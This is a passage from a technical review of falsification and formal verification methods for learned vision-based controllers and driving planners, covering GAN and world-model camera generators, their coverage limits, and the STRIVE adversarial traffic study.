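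This search can't find a counter-example in a cell that the verification has already proved safe, provided that both use the same generator and latent range. It is useful in the inconclusive cells, and for the large generator that the verification tools could not handle. The initial states also need sensible limits. If the aircraft can start at the runway's edge, pointing outwards, the search will return that start as its first counter-example, and we will learn nothing about the camera network.

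Akinwande and colleagues carried out a simple search of this kind on the braking benchmark. They sampled 5,000 combinations of initial state and latent vectors in every cell, simulated each in the loop, and repeated any run that ended in a collision using more precise arithmetic. Sampling found most of the failures, and together with a few rounds of more targeted search it identified 3,464 of the 10,000 cells as unsafe.

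Most of those cells would be unsafe with any controller. In their model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. The search found failures in 34.6 per cent of the grid, but in 31.5 per cent of the grid the car could not stop in time even if it braked fully at once. Only the failures outside that 31.5 per cent can reveal a fault in the controller or its reading of the pictures. A falsification study that counts failures should therefore also report how many would remain with perfect perception.

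### How much of the real variety the generator covers

Katz and colleagues proposed a recall metric to measure how much of the training data their generator covers. For each training picture, it takes the distance to the closest generated picture. If all the distances are small, the generator can produce something close to every training picture. A group of large distances suggests that there is a kind of picture it doesn't produce.

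The metric exposed mode collapse, which is hard to notice by looking at a generator's output. If a generator always draws the centreline dash in the same place, each picture still looks correct. Comparing each real picture with the generated ones reveals the missing positions, because real pictures with the dash elsewhere have no close match. Falsification with such a generator could miss the fault that Julian and colleagues found, because that fault depended on where the dashes were.

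A small distance between a training picture and its nearest match does not guarantee the same steering command. If the metric uses ordinary Euclidean distance, changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 moves a picture by only $0.028\sqrt{128} \approx 0.32$, and we know such changes can matter. Comparing the steering commands for the two pictures as well would be more informative. For a conditional generator, the match should also belong to the same state, because a similar picture that the generator produces only for another position is of no use in the loop.

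The metric also does not measure whether the generator's pictures are realistic. A generator that could produce every possible arrangement of pixels would have a perfect recall score, even though most of its output would be static. Katz and colleagues found artefacts in some of their generator's pictures and removed these by reducing the limit on each latent coordinate from 1 to 0.8, which left a square with 64 per cent of the original area. Nobody knows what share of the plausible pictures this also removed, because equal areas of latent space need not contain equal variety.

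The cut can never improve the recall score, because the nearest match in a smaller set of generated pictures is at best as close as before. An engineer could compute the metric at several limits to see how much coverage is lost as the pictures get cleaner. A smaller range makes the guarantee easier to prove but narrower. In a search, it removes some false alarms but also misses any real faults that show up only in the excluded pictures.

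The braking benchmark is an extreme example of this trade-off. Its generator received four latent coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the analysis limits each of them to between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability that a coordinate falls in that interval is 0.8 per cent, and the probability that all four do is about four in a billion. The benchmark therefore allows hardly any variation in the camera image at a given distance, and mainly tests whether the controller copes with different distances and speeds.

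The recall metric is computed only on the training pictures, so even a perfect score would not show that conditions are missing from them. The taxiing pictures did not cover the changes in light and weather that an aircraft encounters over a year. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) treats the time of day and the clouds as variables for a similar taxiing controller in X-Plane, and the controller's failures change with both.

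### Picture sequences that no runway could produce

The generator produces each picture from the current state and a new latent vector, without using the previous picture. On a real runway, consecutive pictures are closely related. The aircraft rolls 5 metres in a second, so the dashes move that much closer to the camera, while the light and the condition of the paint hardly change.

Suppose the painted pattern repeats every 60 metres, with a dash of 36 metres and a gap of 24. An aircraft at 5 metres per second spends about seven seconds beside the dash and five beside the gap. If the latent vector controls which part of the pattern is in view, a search that chooses it freely can place the aircraft beside a gap in all 16 pictures, as if the dashes had disappeared. It can also choose the dash or the gap each second, whichever misleads the network more. A validator that checks pictures one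 at a time would accept the whole run, because each picture is plausible.

This freedom does not invalidate a proof of safety, because if no sequence of latent vectors can drive the aircraft off the runway, no realistic sequence can either. The only drawback is that the analysis must also allow for impossible sequences, which may leave more cells inconclusive. A search, however, looks for the worst sequence it can find, which may well be impossible.

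Drawing latent vectors independently also misstates the probability of failure. Suppose one in a hundred latent vectors produces a misleading picture in any state, and the aircraft leaves the runway after five such pictures in a row. With independent draws, the probability of five in a row is one in ten billion. But if the cause is a long shadow or a stretch of worn paint, one misleading picture will usually be followed by another, and the probability could be close to one in a hundred. A random test with independent latent vectors would almost never find this failure, even though a persistent cause is more realistic than five unrelated errors.

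The simplest remedy is to choose one latent vector for the whole run. This reduces the search to four unknowns and suits conditions such as light, but it keeps the dashes fixed in the picture while the aircraft moves. A penalty on the change in $z$ from one picture to the next would allow gradual variation, but it wouldn't make the dashes pass at the rate set by the aircraft's speed. To reproduce that rate, the generator would need the distance along the runway as a third state variable. The simulation would then update this distance at every step, and the latent vector would only have to represent conditions that stay nearly constant.

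A simulator provides this consistency automatically. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers* includes the distance along the runway in the aircraft's state and takes its pictures from X-Plane. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applies falsification to TaxiNet, a taxiing network from Boeing, by searching over six scene parameters, including the starting position and heading, the weather and the time of day. The parameters describe a whole run, so the pictures agree with one another, and an engineer can read the conditions of a failure from them. But the simulator's settings limit the range of scenes, and the search has to wait for the simulator to draw every picture.

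Cai and colleagues mention GANs that generate video as a direction for future work, though these would make verification even harder. Later learned camera models have begun to give latent coordinates a physical meaning, but the analysis by Akinwande and colleagues still lets the coordinates change freely at every step. In the original taxiing generator, the coordinates have no physical meaning, which makes a counter-example difficult to check. An engineer can set X-Plane to the same position and heading, but can't tell from a latent vector of (0.3, −0.7) which part of the runway or what kind of light to choose.

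## After the GAN: learned camera models of 2025 and 2026

The taxiing generator's latent vectors have no physical meaning, so its counter-examples are hard to check in a simulator. Three later studies handle the variation between pictures of the same state in different ways. One keeps the latent vector and assumes a limit on the generator's error, another removes the vector, and the most recent replaces it with a physical quantity, the height of the sun. All three mainly aim to prove safety. A violation found with the learned camera matters for falsification only if it also occurs with the camera it replaces.

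### A limit on the generator's error

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use a conditional GAN much like the one for taxiing, with ten latent coordinates and greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. Write $h(s,\omega)$ for the real camera's picture in state $s$ under conditions $\omega$, such as light and weather, and $g(s,z)$ for a generated picture. They assume that

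$$\sup_{s,\,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ \lVert h(s,\omega) - g(s,z) \rVert \leq \epsilon.$$

The inner part finds the latent vector whose generated picture best matches a particular real picture. The outer part takes the worst of these matches over all states and conditions. So at every position and in any light, the generator must be able to produce a picture within $\epsilon$ of what the camera would record. Like the taxiing study's recall metric, which measured a similar distance but only for the training pictures, this requirement concerns coverage, not realism.

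If the assumption holds, a proof carries over to the real vehicle. At each step, the analysis considers every picture within $\epsilon$ of a generated one, which includes the real picture. The computed states therefore include every state the real vehicle can reach, so if all the computed states are safe, the vehicle is safe.

The difficulty of such a proof depends on $\epsilon$. Ma and colleagues report neither its value nor the norm they use. If the norm is the largest difference in any pixel, the analysis has to let each of the 128 pixels vary independently by up to $\epsilon$. Julian and colleagues let their noise vary in the same way, and 0.028 of the brightness range was enough to drive a taxiing aircraft off its taxiway. For a controller as sensitive as theirs, a proof would probably fail unless the generator matched every real picture more closely than that.

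Recorded data can refute the assumption but can't confirm it. A verification tool can compute a lower bound on the distance between a recorded picture and everything the generator produces in the same state. If the bound exceeds $\epsilon$ for even one picture, the assumption is false. Confirming it would require pictures of every state in all conditions, including weather that nobody has filmed.

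Held-out pictures support a weaker, statistical version. If $n$ pictures drawn at random from normal use all lie within $\epsilon$, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about $3/n$ of such pictures lie beyond it. Ma and colleagues used 400 hand-labelled pictures to adapt their generator for experiments with a one-tenth-scale car. Even if these had been independent test pictures and all had passed, up to 0.75 per cent of the car's pictures could lie outside the limit. At that rate, a run of 200 independent pictures would have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

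The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because the analysis covers all latent vectors but only a random sample of starting states. If it proves $|V|$ of $N$ sampled states safe, then with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{a random starting state is safe}) \geq \frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Ma and colleagues sampled 2,000 states, so the deduction at 95 per cent confidence is 3 percentage points. If 1,900 proofs succeeded, at least 92 per cent of starting states would be safe, provided that the assumption about $\epsilon$ holds. A larger sample would reduce the deduction but provide no information about $\epsilon$.

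They also train the controller with the generator. One term of the loss narrows the range of positions that the analysis can't rule out, and training returns more often to starting states where this range is wide. The controller learns to be provably safe on generated pictures, so driving well on them becomes weaker evidence that it will drive well on real ones.

A falsifier needs the assumption in the opposite direction:

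$$\sup_{s,\,z}\ \inf_{\omega}\ \lVert g(s,z) - h(s,\omega) \rVert \leq \epsilon'.$$

Every generated picture must then have a real one close to it. A counter-example would still not be reliable, because the matching conditions $\omega$ could change abruptly from one picture to the next, and the controller might respond differently to the real pictures.

Ma and colleagues tested their controllers outside the generator, in X-Plane, in the driving simulator CARLA and on the small car. They started from 100 random states and measured how closely the vehicle kept to the centre of its lane. They did not target the starting states for which the proof had failed or replay any counter-example, so it is not known whether those states lead to real failures.

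### One picture for each state

*Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent vector. A world model is a network that predicts what a system's sensors will record. This one is a decoder that takes a physical state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns a single greyscale picture of 96 by 96 pixels. A search with this model chooses only the starting state, and a tester can check the result by setting a simulator to the same state.

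Training minimises the sum of a weighted picture error and a control error:

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(\hat I_{ij} - I_{ij})^2 + \lambda\,\lVert C(\hat I) - C(I)\rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the real picture, $\hat I$ the generated one, $H$ and $W$ the picture's height and width, and $C$ the controller.

The weights $w_{ij}$ emphasise the parts of the picture that matter for control. Without them, the decoder could neglect small objects. If a black pole covers 100 of the 9,216 pixels on a white background, a picture that omits the pole has a mean squared error of only 0.011. An earlier version of the study gives dark pixels more weight, because the pole, car or track is darker than the background in its examples. The revised version uses saliency, which usually measures how strongly a network's output responds to each pixel. Saliency would also work for a pale object on a dark road.

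The second term, the control-consistency loss, compares the controller's actions on the two pictures. It penalises a picture that looks right but places the pole slightly too far left, if the controller reacts to the difference. Geng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 so that this term doesn't dominate the first. The term also fits the camera model to one controller, so an engineer who repairs the controller after finding a fault should check the camera model again and may have to retrain it.

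The deterministic model had lower error than a conditional GAN on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a pendulum, and braking behind another car. Its image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower, and the error in the controller's action was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. The sets of reachable states computed with it were 2 to 637 times smaller.

The deterministic model's sets are smaller partly because it has no latent vector, while an analysis of the GAN has to allow for every latent vector in the permitted range. Geng and colleagues let each latent coordinate range from −0.8 to 0.8, as in the taxiing study. The braking benchmark by Cai and colleagues allows only −0.01 to 0.01. A range that narrow would have made the GAN's sets smaller too, though a small set is useful only if the real system stays inside it.

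In an earlier version of the study, Geng and colleagues measured this directly. They ran each system twice from each starting state, once with the learned camera and once with the original (in these tasks, the simulator's own). For each pair of runs, they recorded the largest distance $\delta$ between the two states at any step. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sorts $k$ such distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil 0.95(k+1) \rceil$ as a bound. For a new starting state drawn at random, the two runs stay within this distance of each other with at least 95 per cent probability. The analysis enlarges its final set of states by the bound before checking whether the system has reached its goal.

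The first three rows of the table give the bound for each camera model. The last two give the share of truly safe cells that the analysis proved safe with the deterministic model, before and after it enlarged the set.

| | Cart and pole | Hill | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, conditional GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
| Bound, no control loss | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
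| Bound, with control loss | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Safe cells proved, not enlarged | 85% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Safe cells proved, enlarged | 13% | 94% | 65% | 97% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the latent vector, and the control loss adds a little on every task. The pole must end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright. Allowing for an error of 0.093 radians leaves 0.116 radians for the computed set, which explains why so few proofs still hold. The GAN's bound is larger than 0.209 radians, so no proof could hold with it.

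The 95 per cent describes starting states drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to counter-examples. A falsifier selects states because the controller fails there when run with the learned camera, and those may be the states where the learned camera is most wrong.

To check their proofs, Geng and colleagues also ran the controller with the simulator's camera from 100 starting states in every cell. In all four tasks, no run failed in a cell with a proof. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that results from a learned camera carry over to the original. However, 100 successful runs can't rule out failures in up to about 3 per cent of a cell's starting states. The study doesn't systematically replay individual failures, but it shows one for the car on the hill, where both the computed states and the run with the simulator's camera miss the goal.

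Their results for the GAN are harder to interpret. They write that its analysis marked every cell unsafe on the hill and braking tasks, but they report a recall of 1 and a true negative rate of 0. If "positive" means "safe", as it does in their discussion of their own model, those scores mean that the analysis marked every cell safe.

### What a single picture leaves out

The four tasks could not reveal the main drawback of removing the latent vector, because Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function that returns one picture for each state. Outdoors, the same state produces many pictures. Suppose a stretch of road is in sunshine half the time and in shadow the other half. Minimising squared error then pushes the model towards a half-shadow that may never occur, much like the blurred edges in a VAE's pictures.

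The control-consistency loss averages the commands in the same way. If the controller steers 5 degrees left in sunshine and 5 degrees right in shadow, this loss is lowest for a picture that makes the controller steer straight. A search over starting states would then miss the fault, because the car would hold its course with the learned camera, although the real car would veer off in either light. Geng and colleagues treat this kind of variation as modelling error and acknowledge that their decoder struggles with large changes in lighting.

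The model can still explore uncertainty in the vehicle itself. The revised study includes a braking task whose starting state consists of four numbers: distance, speed, brake strength and a base deceleration. The camera model receives only the first two. The car must avoid a collision but stop no more than 3.5 metres from the car ahead, so the robustness is

$$\rho = \min\Big(\min_t d_t,\ 3.5 - d_T\Big),$$

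where $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$ and $d_T$ the final distance. Braking too hard also violates this requirement. A car that brakes fully at once from 7 metres at 6.2 metres per second stops about 5 metres short. About 80 per cent of 50,176 random starting states satisfied the requirement. A tester could reproduce any of the remaining ones in a simulator, because all four numbers have a physical meaning.

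### The height of the sun as a latent coordinate

Akinwande and colleagues apply the same principle to the camera's surroundings. Their stochastic world model keeps a latent input but gives it a physical meaning. For the colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent coordinate is the sun's altitude, between 0 and 90 degrees. The network itself is deterministic, so the same state and altitude always give the same picture.

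Akinwande and colleagues collected 13,056 pictures from 240 runs in CARLA, each at a single sun altitude, and recorded the state and the altitude with every picture. The network learns to reproduce each picture directly, without a discriminator. Because it receives the altitude, it doesn't have to average noon and sunset into one picture. Unlike Geng and colleagues, they never tune the model to the controller, so they can use it to test several controllers.

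The state determines the layout of the picture. The altitude $z$ then enters near the end, in two steps of the form

$$F' = (1 + \gamma(z)) \odot F + \beta(z),$$

where $F$ is a stack of intermediate pictures, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant. Each intermediate picture is rescaled and shifted as a whole. This suits changes in brightness and colour but is less suitable for shadows, which grow longer as the sun sinks, because the altitude can only strengthen or weaken patterns that the state has already fixed. Rain, cloud and the sun's compass direction have no coordinate, so a search can't vary them.

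On 2,487 held-out colour pictures, the world model had a root mean square error of 0.118 and a structural similarity of 0.823. A GAN with over 130 times as many parameters scored 0.191 and 0.489. This comparison is biased towards the world model because it received the true altitude for each picture, while the GAN's latent vector stayed at the middle of its range. The test pictures also came from the same set of simulator runs as the world model's training pictures, whereas the GAN had learned from data that Cai and colleagues did not publish. The taxiing pictures allow a fairer comparison because Akinwande and colleagues trained a GAN and their world models on the same pictures. The error fell from 0.041 with the GAN to 0.032 with a world model, a smaller but still clear improvement.

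### Falsification and proof in one procedure

The same study combines falsification with verification. It divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second and applies increasingly computationally intensive methods to each. Falsification and verification each handle the cells that the other can't settle.

1. Falsification simulates random starting states and latent values from the cell. A run that ends in a collision settles the cell as unsafe, and the work on it stops.
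2. Forward analysis computes limits on all possible pictures, commands and states, step by step. If these limits exclude a collision until the car has stopped, the cell is safe.
3. Refinement splits an unsettled cell into as many as 36 parts, and in a few cases 144, and computes tighter limits for each. The cell is safe only if every part is.
4. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one calculation, which preserves the connection between successive states.
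5. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which earlier states could lead to it. If the forward limits at some moment contain none of these states, the cell is safe.

The backward step helps because it lets the forward analysis stop once the car can no longer collide. In this benchmark the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even when the controller doesn't brake, so from 5 metres per second it stops within about 5.1 metres whatever the camera shows. Once the forward analysis has shown that the car is moving at 5 metres per second or less and is at least 6 metres from the obstacle, no later picture can cause a collision.

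Falsification saves effort because no refinement can prove an unsafe cell safe. The table gives the number of cells that each method settled.

| | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
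| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

The procedure settled the whole grid with the GAN, including the 38 per cent that Cai and colleagues had left open. It settled just over 80 per cent with the world model, in 550 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells, and they estimate that the full colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

It is unclear how well this would work on other systems. Most of the proofs came from backward analysis, which benefits from the car slowing down by itself. An aircraft taxiing at constant speed lacks this advantage, and Akinwande and colleagues did not run the procedure on the taxiing benchmark.

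The colour results also use a controller that is easier to verify than the original benchmark's. Cai and colleagues' network for estimating distance uses attention, which relates distant parts of a picture but is difficult to bound tightly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network for the main experiment, then compared several networks on a small part of the grid. In just under ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was much harder to prove safe, although it was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38. Falsification avoids this difficulty because it only has to run the network.

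### Replaying a counter-example outside the model

Whenever a run ends in a collision, Akinwande and colleagues repeat it in more precise arithmetic with the same learned camera. This can expose rounding errors but not errors in the generated images. They report no replay in CARLA. In about 3,150 of the 10,000 cells, the car can't stop in time even with full braking, which is enough to explain those failures without the camera. That leaves about 350 unsafe cells in the colour benchmark where either the controller or the learned camera could be at fault, and only a replay in CARLA could show which.

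They do write that earlier work has shown that failures in world models transfer to real systems, but the study they cite, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different problem. Ward and colleagues train a world model on recordings of normal robot behaviour and use it as an alarm while a robot works. The system reports abnormal behaviour when the model's prediction error, or its uncertainty about the next sensor readings, exceeds a threshold. In one test, a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block into a slot, and the researchers caused failures by changing the block's colour or reducing its friction. Because the alarm detects failures that occur outside the model, the study provides no evidence that a failure found by searching inside a model will recur on a robot.

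The sun's altitude makes a failing run fairly easy to replay in CARLA. However, the analysis lets the altitude change at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. A tester should first repeat the search with one altitude for the whole run, leaving only distance, speed and altitude as unknowns. CARLA can then start from the values in the failing run and give the controller its own pictures at every step.

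If the collision recurs, the counter-example no longer depends on the learned camera, though it still depends on CARLA's rendering. If it doesn't recur, the tester can find the first step at which the two runs' commands differ noticeably, compare the pictures at that step, and add the simulator's pictures from that run to the training set. Kundu and colleagues use a similar routine with learned models of a system's motion. A run lasts at most 11.9 seconds, so one replay for each of the 350 cells would take about 70 minutes at real-time speed.

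Replaying failing runs can expose only false alarms. To find failures that the learned camera model misses, testers must also run the simulator from starting states that appear safe, as Geng and colleagues did, and vary the conditions that the model leaves out.

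## A VAE of human traffic: the STRIVE study of driving planners

An automated car can detect every vehicle around it correctly and still hit one, because it also has to anticipate what other drivers will do. The planner is the software that predicts their movements and chooses the car's path. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a method that tests planners by changing how the surrounding traffic moves. The planner receives the exact positions of all vehicles, so detection errors cannot explain a collision.

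Here the generated input is a set of trajectories. Ten vehicles tracked for six seconds, with two positions per second, give 240 coordinates. A search that varied these freely would make cars jump sideways or drive through one another. Equations of motion rule out the jumps, but they still allow a driver to swerve across three lanes for no reason. Rempe and colleagues therefore used recordings to learn how drivers usually move and react to each other.

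### One latent vector for each vehicle

STRIVE's traffic model is a conditional VAE, which means that its networks also receive known facts about the situation. These facts, denoted $c$, are the local map and the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement. The model generates the next six seconds of movement.

An ordinary VAE uses the same standard normal distribution for every latent vector. In STRIVE, a prior network computes a separate distribution for each vehicle $i$ from the situation:

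$$p(z^i \mid c) = N\big(\mu^i(c),\ \sigma^i(c)^2\big).$$

A latent vector that decodes to a left turn can therefore be likely for a car in a turning lane and unlikely for a car on a motorway. Each $z^i$ has 32 coordinates, more than the 24 numbers needed to list a vehicle's positions, so unlike the image generators, this generator doesn't shorten the input. It is useful because likely latent vectors mostly decode to normal driving.

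In each half-second step, the decoder combines information about all the vehicles and predicts how each one accelerates and turns. A kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations for a vehicle that cannot slide sideways, then computes the next positions. The traffic model predicted real traffic slightly better without these equations, with an error after six seconds of 3.45 metres instead of 3.54 for the best of ten predictions. Rempe and colleagues kept them because they guarantee physically possible motion even when the search chooses a very unusual latent vector.

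The training data came from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. The loss has the two usual VAE terms, but with the prior network's distribution in place of the standard normal. It also includes penalties for hitting other vehicles or leaving the drivable area.

### From a recorded scene to a collision

STRIVE starts from eight seconds of real traffic and keeps the first two fixed. The encoder turns the other six into latent vectors, and a short optimisation adjusts these until the decoded trajectories closely match the recording. The search then changes the latent vectors of every vehicle except the planner's in 200 gradient steps.

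Rempe and colleagues don't use STL, but their requirement is easy to write in it. Let $d_i(t)$ be the gap between the outlines of the planner's car and vehicle $i$, with a negative value if they overlap. "No collision" and its robustness are

$$\Box_{[0,6]} \bigwedge_i \big(d_i(t) \geq 0\big), \qquad \rho = \min_t\, \min_i\, d_i(t).$$

The minimum depends on one vehicle at one moment, so its gradient ignores all the others. STRIVE uses a smoother measure, based on the distance between vehicle centres. With $p_t^i$ for the position of vehicle $i$ and $\hat p_t$ for the position of the planner's car, the adversarial term is

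$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i,t} \delta_t^i\, \lVert p_t^i - \hat p_t \rVert^2, \qquad \delta_t^i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert p_t^i - \hat p_t \rVert)}{\sum_{j,u} \exp(-\lVert p_u^j - \hat p_u \rVert)}.$$

The weights $\delta_t^i$ add up to 1 and are largest where a vehicle comes closest to the planner's car. If one car's closest distance is 5 metres and another's is 8, and all other distances are much larger, the first gets 95 per cent of the weight. Nobody has to choose the attacker in advance, and the search can switch to another vehicle if that one gets closer. Vehicles behind the planner's car get a weight of zero, to discourage deliberate rear-end collisions.

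A second term penalises unlikely latent vectors:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \log p(z^i \mid c), \qquad w_i = \gamma_i + 0.005\,(1-\gamma_i), \qquad \gamma_i = 1 - \sum_t \delta_t^i.$$

The full objective is $2L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{prior}} + L_{\text{init}} + L_{\text{coll}}$. The term $L_{\text{init}}$ pulls the latent vectors towards those of the recording, and $L_{\text{coll}}$ penalises the other vehicles for leaving the road or colliding with each other.

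The search can't leave a hard latent box like the one in the DFV study. A penalty only discourages it from moving far from the mean, and the penalty on the attacker is very weak. Suppose there are ten other vehicles and nearly all the weight is on one of them at one moment. Reducing its distance from 5 metres to 4 lowers the weighted adversarial term by $2 \times (25 - 16) = 18$. Moving one of its latent coordinates from the mean to ten standard deviations away adds only about 0.025 to the prior term. The same move by a distant bystander, whose weight $w_i$ is close to 1, adds about 5.

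Rempe and colleagues chose this arrangement because the training data contain no collisions, and a strong prior penalty made them difficult to cause. They set the weights by inspecting a few generated scenes. In the resulting scenes, most drivers behave typically, but one may behave unusually.

### A stand-in for the planner

To use gradients, the search must compute how a change in another car's latent vector affects that car's distance from the planner's car. A planner is often a conventional program that provides no derivatives, so STRIVE represents the planner's car as one more vehicle in the traffic model, with its own latent vector $z^{\text{plan}}$.

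In each iteration, the decoder produces trajectories for all vehicles, including this stand-in. The real planner then drives through the generated traffic. One update changes $z^{\text{plan}}$ to bring the stand-in's path closer to the real planner's, and another changes the remaining latent vectors to bring a vehicle closer to the stand-in. The stand-in has to match the planner only in the current scene, which is easier than imitating it in every scene.

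At the end of the search, the stand-in's average position error was 0.28 metres for one planner and 1.23 metres for the other. Errors of this size can misdirect the search, but they can't create a false collision as long as the final check uses the real planner's path. A larger concern is that the stand-in responds to changes in traffic as drivers in the recordings would, so its gradient may be wrong where the planner reacts differently. Estimating the gradient by rerunning the planner with small changes instead was about 40 times slower and took several hours per scene.

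### Whether the collision was avoidable

If several cars box in the planner's car, the collision is weak evidence of a flaw in the planner. STRIVE runs a second search after each collision it finds. The optimiser keeps the other vehicles as close to their trajectories as the model allows and changes $z^{\text{plan}}$ to find a likely path without a collision. It checks this path for eight seconds instead of six, so that the car does not end up where a crash is unavoidable. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scene.

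This test can be too generous because the optimiser knows the whole future, so it may avoid an attack before any driver could notice it. In one example, it avoids the collision by not entering the roundabout. The test can also be too strict, because a failed search doesn't prove that no safe path exists. Rempe and colleagues tried 432 settings of their own planner on generated scenes. On average, 29.8 per cent of the settings avoided the collision in scenes where the search had found a solution, and 11.8 per cent did so where it had found none. The second group was harder, but some of its collisions were avoidable.

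### Collisions and plausibility

Neither of the two planners in the main experiment was a neural network. The Replay planner repeats the recorded path and ignores the traffic. The rule-based planner predicts that other vehicles will follow their lanes, estimates the probability of a collision for several candidate paths, and takes the one that covers the most distance at an acceptable risk. It replans five times a second but can't change lanes.

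A filter kept fewer than 500 of the 1,200 recorded sequences, those in which a collision seemed feasible. For each sequence, it sampled 20 futures from the traffic model and checked whether any vehicle came within 10 metres of the planner's car without being behind it.

| | Replay | Rule-based, original scenes | Rule-based, STRIVE scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 43.7% | 1.2% | 27.4% |
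| Collisions with a solution | 82.4% | – | 86.8% |
| Relative speed at impact, m/s | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.7 |

For the rule-based planner, the search ran on 496 scenes and produced about 136 collisions, of which about 118 had a solution. A scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes.

To find out what the traffic model contributes, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a baseline that has no learned model and directly optimises the accelerations of one preselected attacker, again with the bicycle equations and penalties for collisions and harsh driving. On the 139 scenes in which both methods made Replay collide, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 metres per second squared) and left the drivable area less often (10.8 against 16.5 per cent). They also stayed closer to the nearest recorded trajectory (0.72 against 0.97 metres), and more of their collisions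 had a solution (83.5 against 73.4 per cent).

The negative log-likelihood of the attacker's latent vector was 323 for STRIVE and 963 for the baseline. This comparison is biased towards STRIVE, because the model that scores the attackers also guided its search. Even 323 is far from typical. If every coordinate had a standard deviation of 1, the vector would lie about 24 standard deviations from the mean, whereas an ordinary sample with 32 coordinates lies at about 5.7. The attacker's plausibility therefore depends mostly on the bicycle equations and on how the decoder behaves far outside its training range. Rempe and colleagues judged the scenes by eye and report no ratings from independent assessors.

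The attackers' off-road driving may have less to do with the attack, since 10.6 per cent of the traffic model's ordinary predictions also left the drivable area in a separate test on cars and trucks.

Rempe and colleagues then removed parts of the objective and repeated the search against the rule-based planner. The last three columns cover only the collisions each version caused.

| Objective | Collisions | With a solution | Attacker off the road | Attacker's negative log-likelihood |
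|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.4% | 86.8% | 13.3% | 556 |
| No prior term | 27.2% | 83.9% | 19.1% | 572 |
| No collision or off-road penalties | 38.0% | 82.1% | 19.6% | 541 |
| No pull towards the recording | 34.6% | 80.1% | 18.3% | 612 |
| Same, with the full prior penalty on the attacker | 30.5% | 76.1% | 14.2% | 110 |
| Same, with every vehicle attacking at every moment | 45.9% | 58.1% | 26.4% | 231 |

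Removing the prior term hardly changed the collision rate, as expected given how lightly it penalises the attacker. In the fourth and fifth rows, where the attacker receives the full penalty, its behaviour becomes much more typical and the collision rate falls by only about four percentage points. Making attacks plausible seems to reduce collisions less than the default weights suggest.

The version in which every vehicle attacks produced the most collisions, but many had no solution. It produced collisions with a solution in 26.7 per cent of its starting scenes, compared with 23.8 per cent for the full objective, a much smaller difference than in total collisions.

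Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model*, reran STRIVE on nuScenes with a rule-based planner. The attacker hit the planner's car in 22.7 per cent of scenes and left the road in 18.9 per cent. They then added a diffusion model that generates latent vectors for STRIVE's VAE, which raised the collision rate to 38.2 per cent and reduced off-road driving to 11.5 per cent. The diffusion model also cut the time per scene from about ten minutes to three, but its attackers hit bystanders in 5.7 per cent of scenes, up from 0.9 per cent.

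### Faults found, and accidents the model rarely produces

Head-on collisions were the most common type. The rule-based planner can't leave its lane, so it stays in the path of an oncoming car even when there is room to swerve. The search exposed this limitation without being given any information about it.

Adjusting the planner's settings helped only partly. The planner crashed in 68.6 per cent of new attacked scenes that it could survive with at least one setting. Tuning it on a mixture of ordinary and attacked scenes reduced this to 51.4 per cent but raised collisions in ordinary traffic from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Rempe and colleagues then added a small neural network that switches to a second group of settings when it detects danger. This version crashed in 54.3 per cent of attacked scenes and 4.6 per cent of ordinary ones. They did not run a new search against the repaired planner, though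 one might have found other weaknesses.

The learned model also makes some realistic accidents hard to find. Parked cars seldom pull out in the recordings, so STRIVE has difficulty generating one that does. Other models that imitate recorded drivers have the same problem, which *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) attributes to training data that consist mostly of uneventful driving.

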